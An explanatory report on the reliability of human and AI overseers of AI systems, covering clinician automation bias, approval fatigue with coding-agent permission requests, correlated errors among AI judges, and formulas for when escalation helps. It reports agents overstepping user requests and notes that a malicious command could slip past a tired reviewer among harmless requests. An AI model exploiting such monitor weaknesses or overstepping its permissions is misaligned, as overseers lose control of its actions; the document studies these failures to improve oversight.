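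The cited sources had a mixed effect. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of the correct advice that could have helped them, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when they saw support, they also kept only 8 of 23 correct answers of their own that CORA contradicted, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. The doctors judged the support themselves, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Even so, developers who give overseers evidence to check should first find out whether people can tell when the evidence does not support the conclusion.

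A lung pathology trial looks more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the model's output in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of these (0.2% of all observations), they adopted a wrong answer from the model. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the observations where it could have. That is still well below the 35% in the dermatology study, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 120 include cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway.

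### When the system is better than its overseer

When an overseer knows less than the system, the overseer is wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose a model is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, its overseer is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the model will be right on 19 of those. An overseer who always trusts their own judgement raises the error rate from 5% to 20%, and one who always defers leaves it at 5%. To help, an overseer has to pick out the 4 disagreements in which the model is wrong without overturning too many of the other 19.

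The same overseer can therefore go from useful to harmful as models improve. If the dermatology doctors kept correcting the same share of wrong answers and changing the same share of right answers to wrong ones, they would lower one model's error rate from 30% to about 27% but raise a better model's from 5% to about 13%. In practice, doctors would probably learn to override the better model less often, but they would then also be less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

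In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built and tested a version of AMIE, the company's diagnostic chatbot, that questions patients but may not give them medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A doctor then edits these and decides whether to send the message.

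Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took on the same role as AMIE. The overseeing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had written each draft. Other doctors then rated the original and edited drafts.

| Who wrote the draft | Leading diagnosis correct | Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis |
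|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 20% |

The overseers improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They helped more when the drafts were weaker. Since they did not know which drafts came from AMIE, distrust of AI cannot explain the difference.

The 13 may be an overestimate of the damage. Many edits only shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind the diagnosis, and the raters may have marked the notes down for that. Some overseers also wanted to question the patient themselves but could not. The overseers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented. Reviewing a case still took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study.

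*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials, from 2024 to 2026, of doctors working with GPT-4 and similar models. Doctors with a model did not reliably outperform the model alone in any of the trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the latest, doctors improved whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own, but they again did not clearly outperform the model alone.

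An overseer who rarely needs to step in has little to do. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) followed AMIE's use with real patients in a primary care clinic, where safety supervisors watched each conversation. The supervisors who were interviewed said they mainly observed, apart from helping patients log in and set up their microphones.

A less able overseer can still help by knowing something the system does not. The London arbitrators who dismissed many of an AI system's correct flags also had earlier mammograms, which the system could not use. Likewise, a user may know less than a coding agent about a command but more about whether anyone still needs the files it would delete. If the agent only asks the user to approve the command, it is asking about what the user knows less well.

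### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents have usually asked the user to approve the command itself. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. They may find plans easier to judge than commands, although people also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach.

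To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). The company's auto-mode classifier stopped 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
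| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only 6 of its 116 misses, and the joint miss rate would have been 10.4% instead of 11.0%. They also became less attentive, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who approve everything get there faster.

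Anthropic sells the classifier, and the test conditions favored it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command, so developers working on their own code may be more careful. Anthropic also reports that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It concedes that a person who already reviews every action carefully would arguably lose some safety by switching to the classifier.

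People did much better in a study with fewer requests and more problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another left the decisions to a reviewing model, and a third set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

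The group asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions, the reviewing model about 54%, and the group with rules about 40%. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer than the group approving each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points fewer than the model (3 to 26). People approving each action did at least as well as the model, perhaps because more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real use.

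The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group.

Developers' own accounts suggest that *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up, is common. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence. One respondent complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look harder at requests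 to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Companies have responded by asking people for approval less often. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making the classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues report that a reviewing model in OpenAI's Codex cuts stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. It denied 90% of the actions in a synthetic test of agents that overstep. These changes remove many approvals that offered little protection, but they also mean that people usually don't see the reviewing model's mistakes.

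Some companies have changed what they ask of the people who oversee their AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon product in which the agent can hand control back so a person can change the details of an action or add missing context. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run without any approvals, and that the share rises with experience. Interrupting may be a better use of a person's attention than approving every step, but only when the person can foresee or undo the harm.

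### Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

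In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green argued against relying on such rules. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Worse, requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and it shifts the blame for the algorithm's errors onto the employee who failed to catch them. Green would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit to public review before adoption.

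Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should plan for their failures, as democracies plan for the failures of officials, by building in checks such as collective decisions and accountability. Oversight can serve purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit because of an algorithm may need an official with the authority to hear an appeal, even if that official is no better than the algorithm at spotting errors.

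The experiments support Green's doubts about routine approval. They also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate a model's output. They give less support to abandoning human oversight, because its value varies so much with the task. Given that variation, Green's demand for evidence before adoption makes more sense than a general duty of oversight. An agency could provide that evidence by measuring its own overseers' correction and harmful-override rates.

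The agency could also change its overseers' working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and choosing overseers who do not benefit from approving the output. It also suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. The agency would also need to know how often the agent was wrong, because disagreement would also fall if the agent improved.

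The Act's strictest oversight rule is a form of double reading. When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a database, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

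Requiring both people to agree protects against false matches, though it also rejects some true ones. But both start from the match the system proposed, so a misleading resemblance is likely to fool them both.

The Act requires separate verification but does not require hiding the first person's decision from the second. Its preamble allows one of the two to be the system's operator and suggests that an automatic log of both confirmations could be enough. Such a log could look perfect even if the second person always copied the first, much like the nurses' signatures in the children's hospital. Hiding the first decision from the second person would prevent this copying.

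## Do AI overseers share the errors of the models they check?

A model that reviews an agent's commands doesn't get tired of approving them, but it may overlook the same dangers as the agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three reasons why models from different companies might make the same errors. Their developers train them on much of the same public internet, build them on the same basic architecture (the transformer), and tune them towards answers that people rate highly. A developer may also train one model on the output of another, which can pass on mistakes along with abilities. Some questions are also harder than others, which by the covariance formula is enough to make any two judges tend to fail on the same questions.

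### How similar are the mistakes?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapt a measure that has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they were both right or both wrong on 91%, they would score 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. Goel and colleagues change this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

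The researchers applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The models date from 2024, so the result can't show whether the trend has continued.

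*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
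| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points in the first collection and 2.2 in the second. In the second, the rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, so picking a checker from another company would have removed only a small part of the overlap. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

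Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this trend. When the key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong. These questions make up a larger share of a model's errors the more accurate it is, so they would exaggerate the trend.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Their errors were again strongly correlated, but sharing a developer made no clear difference to the correlation.

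### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

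One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Some of this apparent favouritism may come from the judge's own errors. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. The same judge marks down a more accurate model for correct answers to questions the judge would have got wrong. So an overseer that is less accurate than the agent can both approve the mistakes they share and reject correct work.

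### Three kinds of agreement

Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work as a single oracle with some noise.

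That number is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people independently choose random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both will usually be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, higher than the models'. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is stronger evidence that they share errors.

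Neither the 0.77 nor the 60% from Kim and colleagues can be compared with how often two radiologists miss the same cancer. A mammogram reader has only two options, so two readers who both miss a cancer always give the same wrong answer. They would score 100% on Kim and colleagues' measure even if their misses were independent.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two pairs of models each answer 100 questions with four options.

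| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each model | 20 | 20 |
| Questions both get wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 4 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 100% | 25% |
| Correlation between being wrong | 0 | 0.75 |

Pair A looks worse on Kim and colleagues' measure, though its models err independently. Which pair makes the better chain depends on how the developer uses the second model. If the developer sends every disagreement to a person, errors go unnoticed only when both models give the same wrong answer, which happens four times in each pair. If the second model has to supply the right answer, it can do so for 16 of the first model's 20 errors in pair A, but for only 4 in pair B.

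### Models of 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. With only two options, joint errors are easy to interpret. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

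If two judges each err on 8% of cases, chance would make both err on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both err on about 5%, so the second judge repeats roughly three in five of the first one's errors. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

When three judges with a correlation ρ of 0.56 agree, they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

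Wrong reference labels would also inflate these figures. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent, the correlation would be about 0.2, which leaves most of the 0.56 unexplained. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each case, the correlation among the leading models barely changed, so the leading models' shared errors are apparently not limited to cases that most models find hard.

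Checkers seem to share fewer errors when they review an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on whether an agent's output met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. If overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, the figure for the judges in Hossain and colleagues' study would be over 40%. Some of the overlap is still due to chance, since two independent checkers that each erred on a fifth of items would overlap by 11%.

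*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found more overlap in errors when it compared language models with models built specifically to make such judgments. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these specialised judges, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

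Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when the triangle is long and flat. Agents from several companies made this mistake, though the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the tests had no failures on any input.

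Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared fault. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, and 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

### A checker from another developer

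Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give the best evidence that a checker from a different model family helps. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. One model produces solutions until a checker accepts one, and the gain is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the first model's ordinary accuracy. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker shares more of the model's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

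For the newer reasoning models, the gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Self-checking may also add little because some of these models already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families.

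Other tests are less favourable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers found 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

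Song concedes that this was one of the more favourable pairings of runs and that the records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against its raw output. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors per review than Claude did, so being an outside model did not make up for being weaker. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms were of a new kind that seemed to come from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer could block an unfamiliar new command for the same reason.

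Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, changed only the checker's model family. Their system's auditor, which judges what each piece of evidence establishes, was either a Qwen model, like the rest of the system, or a Gemma model from Google. Verdicts that passed the audit were right 79% of the time with Qwen and 77% with Gemma, and the Gemma-audited verdicts were no more independent of a single Qwen judge's errors. Unlike a mathematical error, which may be specific to one family, ambiguity in a passage affects every model that reads it.

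In Hossain and colleagues' data too, using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own. Using models of different ability reduced shared errors much more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. Whether that independence was worthwhile depended on how much accuracy was lost.

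| Judges who vote | Accuracy on general responses | Accuracy on safety responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All six and five small models | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On general responses, the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the three best models did better without them. On safety, the small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, and including them gave the best result.

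### A different task, more evidence or a tool

A developer can also keep the same model and give it a different job. In Pavlíček and colleagues' main experiment, a small Qwen model read a claim with a packet of evidence and gave a verdict. In the alternative procedure, the same model played several roles. Two roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in the evidence. Another role, the auditor, then judged what each quotation established, without seeing the proposers' arguments. The program derived a verdict from the remaining quotations, or gave none.

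The single judge was right on 186 of 300 claims. Using the other procedure's verdict whenever it reached one raised this to 195. This corrected 16 of the judge's 114 errors (14%) and overturned 7 of its 186 correct verdicts (4%). Asking the same judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost.

A larger Qwen judge gained up to 10 points from this kind of replacement but lost about 5 in 100 of its correct verdicts. It had started with only 156 correct because it gave no verdict on half the claims, and the gain only brought it level with the small judge working alone.

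The new task did not make the model's errors independent either. In an earlier test on 100 claims, the procedure reached 22 wrong verdicts, and the single judge had been wrong on all 22 of those claims.

More evidence has not always helped. In another early test, Pavlíček and colleagues let the judge search an archive of web pages once more and decide again. This tripled the number of model calls but did not change whether any verdict was right. Because the extra search used the same archive, it is a weak test of what a new source could add. A checker may also fail to detect that it lacks the decisive fact. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims.

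Tools are most useful when they settle a point that the models agree on but get wrong. The interceptor programs' 200 acceptance tests did not expose the mistake about circles. A single test with a long, flat triangle could have exposed it, but somebody had to think of that test. Similarly, a developer has to know that backups are the problem before adding an automatic check for them.

### Asking a stronger model

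The larger gains come from consulting a better model. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) let Gemini 3 Flash consult the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on multi-step tasks. A small separate program learned from past tasks when to consult Pro, up to four times per task.

| Tasks completed | Flash alone | Advice when the program chose | Advice at every opportunity, up to four | Pro alone |
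|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 18.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 21.3% | 34.7% | 35.3% | 51.3% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 98.3% |

Selective advice closed 44% to 81% of the gap between the two models, at less than half the cost of using Pro alone. Both models come from Google, so a difference in ability can matter more than a shared family. But Pro did better still when it did the work itself, so the main reason to have it advise instead is cost.

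Asking at every opportunity did worse on software repairs partly because consultations were limited to four. Constant asking probably used them up early, whereas the learned program saved more than half of them for just before the agent handed in its work. With a limit of ten, constant asking reached a success rate of about 55%. In customer service, though, raising the limit to ten lowered the success rate.

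Advice helped most when the agent had failed to check its work. When Flash repaired software alone, this was the main cause of 86% of its failures, or about 106 failures in 150 attempts. With selective advice, that number fell to 26. The most common remaining problem, which accounted for 58% of the failures with advice, was that Flash received relevant advice and did not act on it. An agent that keeps the final say can ignore good advice, as the London arbitrators did when they dismissed correct flags.

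Anthropic reports widely varying gains from its advisor tool. With advice from Opus, the small Haiku model's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% on a test of difficult web searches, but it still scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone. With advice, Sonnet gained 2.7 points on software repairs, but that comparison also changed other settings, including whether Sonnet could reason at length before answering, so the advice may not account for the whole gain.

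Agents are poor at deciding when to ask for advice. When Sowietzki and colleagues left the decision to the model that coordinates the agent's work, it requested advice roughly once every two tasks, usually late, and completed 29% of the software repairs instead of 48%. Their learned program bases the decision on how far the task has progressed, whether errors have appeared and whether the agent has already had advice, without using the model's self-assessment.

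How often models ask for help may also depend little on how reliable their overseer is. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert with a stated accuracy. When asking carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The rate hardly changed, and four of the models, including Qwen3-32B, asked slightly less often. When the penalty for waiting was so large that asking could never improve their score, the models still asked between 20% and 96% of the time. A developer who switches to a less reliable overseer should therefore reset the trigger for escalation, because the agent may keep asking just as often.

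## When does consulting a fallible overseer add safety?

How good an overseer has to be depends on whom they are overseeing. When the overseer's answer replaces the first decider's, three rates determine whether errors fall. Write *e* for the share of escalated cases that the first decider has wrong, *c* for the overseer's correction rate on those errors and *h* for the harmful-override rate on the right answers. The overseer corrects *e* × *c* of the escalated cases and spoils (1 − *e*) × *h* of them, so errors fall only if

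*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

| | *e* | *c* | *h* | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak first decider | 30% | 60% | 10% | 18% | 7% | 19% |
| Better first decider, same overseer | 10% | 60% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Weak first decider, overseer shares its errors | 30% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 31% |

An overseer who reduces a weak decider's errors by more than a third can increase a better decider's errors by nearly a third, because the better decider has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Shared errors lower *c*, because an overseer who would have made the same mistake cannot correct it, but the overseer may still overturn right answers as often as before.

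Consulting breaks even when the first decider's error rate on escalated cases is *e* = *h* / (*c* + *h*), where *c* is the overseer's correction rate and *h* is the harmful-override rate. With a correction rate of 60% and a harmful-override rate of 10%, consulting helps only if the first decider gets more than 14% of the escalated cases wrong. If the correction rate is 20%, the threshold rises to 33%. The dermatology doctors who had the final say over CORA's answers corrected 33.7% of its errors and changed 10.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so their threshold was about 24%, but CORA was wrong only 12.5% of the time.

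Because *e* covers only escalated cases, a good trigger can make an overseer useful even when the first decider is usually right. An agent that gets 5% of its commands wrong might get 30% of the ones it escalates wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), JEV, a cheap judging model, decided the cases it was confident about and passed the other 23% to GPT-6. Together they were right on 90.2% of cases, compared with 90.0% when GPT-6 judged them all, so consulting GPT-6 on the remaining 77% would have brought no detectable gain. Escalating randomly chosen cases at the same cost gave 89.0%.

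Consulting the same overseer repeatedly does not remove the threshold. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that when a language model repeatedly reviews its own answers, its accuracy approaches *c* / (*c* + *h*) whatever its starting accuracy, provided *c* and *h* stay the same in every round. Their formula closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds. With the overseer from the top row of the table, a first decider's error rate of 30% would fall to 19% and then 16%, while an error rate of 10% would rise to 13% and then 14%. A person who reviews the same case twice would probably repeat their first answer, so a second round would change less.

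### When the first decider ignores the review

When an overseer can only object and the first decider revises the answer, the harmful-override rate depends on how readily the first decider gives in. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right. Three reviewer models separately accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

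| Reviewer | Right answers rejected | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Gemini reviewing itself | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When Gemini reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. It kept 15 of them anyway and changed the other 3, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have finished with only 43 right answers, fewer than the 52 it had before the review. A developer who instructs an agent to follow its reviewer's objections could therefore make a fairly harmless reviewer damaging.

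The weak reviewer changed nothing and doubled the cost. The reviewer from another model family corrected 25% of wrong answers and spoiled none of the 52 correct ones, but its true harmful-override rate could still be about 5%. In that case, consulting it would reduce errors only if the original model were wrong more than about 17% of the time. The model it helped was wrong half the time, so this result doesn't show that it would help a model that was wrong a tenth of the time.

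### Unequal harms and the cost of asking

The inequality counts every error equally. To allow for unequal harms, write *a* for the average harm of the errors the overseer corrects, *b* for the average harm of the errors the overseer introduces and *k* for the cost of asking. Consulting is worthwhile if

*e* × *c* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *h* × *b* + *k*.

Suppose the overseer who corrects 6 errors and introduces 9 in every 100 cases is reviewing an agent's commands. The 6 are dangerous commands that the agent would have run, and the 9 are safe commands that the overseer needlessly blocks. Ignoring the burden of asking, consulting the overseer reduces harm if a dangerous command is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless block. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) sets the ratio at 50 to 1 for the worst commands. At that ratio, the overseer prevents as much harm as 300 needless blocks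 would cause, and makes 9 needless blocks.

The same ratio can make an accurate overseer harmful. Suppose the agent would have blocked 18 safe commands and 7 dangerous ones, and the overseer approves them all. Errors fall from 30 to 19, but the overseer prevents 18 units of harm and adds 350. An agent runs this risk if it escalates only the commands it considers dangerous, as does a laboratory that reviews only diagnoses of melanoma.

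Asking also takes time. Suppose an overseer lowers errors from 30 to 19 per 100 cases, and each error takes an hour to repair. Consulting on every case then saves time only if each consultation takes less than 6.6 minutes. Delay can itself do harm, for example when an agent has found an intruder copying files. The agent may do better to take a step that is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting the machine, and then ask.

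Each question also uses attention that the overseer may need for a later one. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The requests came from a set of 125 agent actions, most deliberately hard to judge.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If the agent escalates everything |
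|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did become less attentive as requests accumulated, but the English mammogram readers showed no loss of detection over 40 cases. The simulation is better evidence that *c* and *h* can depend on the number of escalations than of where the safest point lies. It also suggests that an attacker could get a malicious command approved by hiding it among dozens of harmless requests.

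### An overseer who can only stop an action

Many AI overseers, including the classifier in Claude Code, can block an action but cannot order a different one. Such an overseer cannot turn a correct block into a dangerous approval, so adding one never raises the miss rate unless the first check becomes less careful. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between their misses. Both miss a dangerous action with probability

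*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where the last term is the covariance between their misses. If the first check misses 10% of dangerous actions and the overseer misses 20%, both miss 2% if their errors are independent and 8% if the correlation is 0.5. The overseer then catches only a fifth of what the first check missed, instead of four-fifths.

Adding a second judge increases false alarms, because either judge can stop a safe action. If each stops 5% of safe actions, together they stop 9.8% when their false alarms are independent and 7.4% when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation therefore reduces both the benefit of a second check and the false alarms it adds.

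When danger is rare, false alarms can outweigh the benefit of an overseer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous and the first check misses 10 of them. The overseer stops 8 of those 10 if its errors are independent of the first check's, and 2 if the correlation is 0.5. An overseer who also wrongly stops 1% of safe commands raises about 1,000 false alarms, or 125 per extra catch with independent errors and 500 with correlated ones. The first check will already have raised some of those alarms.

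An overseer that catches most unsafe work adds little if it stops safe work almost as often. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested a weak reviewer on code changes written by stronger agents. With current checking tools, the reviewer did not accept 76% of the bad changes, but it also did not accept 66% of the good ones. If 30 of 100 changes were bad, it would hold up 23 of them and 46 good ones, which is little better than holding up 69 at random. The paper recommends using part of the budget for targeted tests, acting directly on any failure that a change causes, and sending only unresolved cases to the reviewer.

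Stopping an agent can also be unsafe. If it has moved half the records from one database to another, blocking its next command may leave both databases unusable. For tasks like this, an overseer who can only stop the agent needs to see the whole plan before the agent begins.

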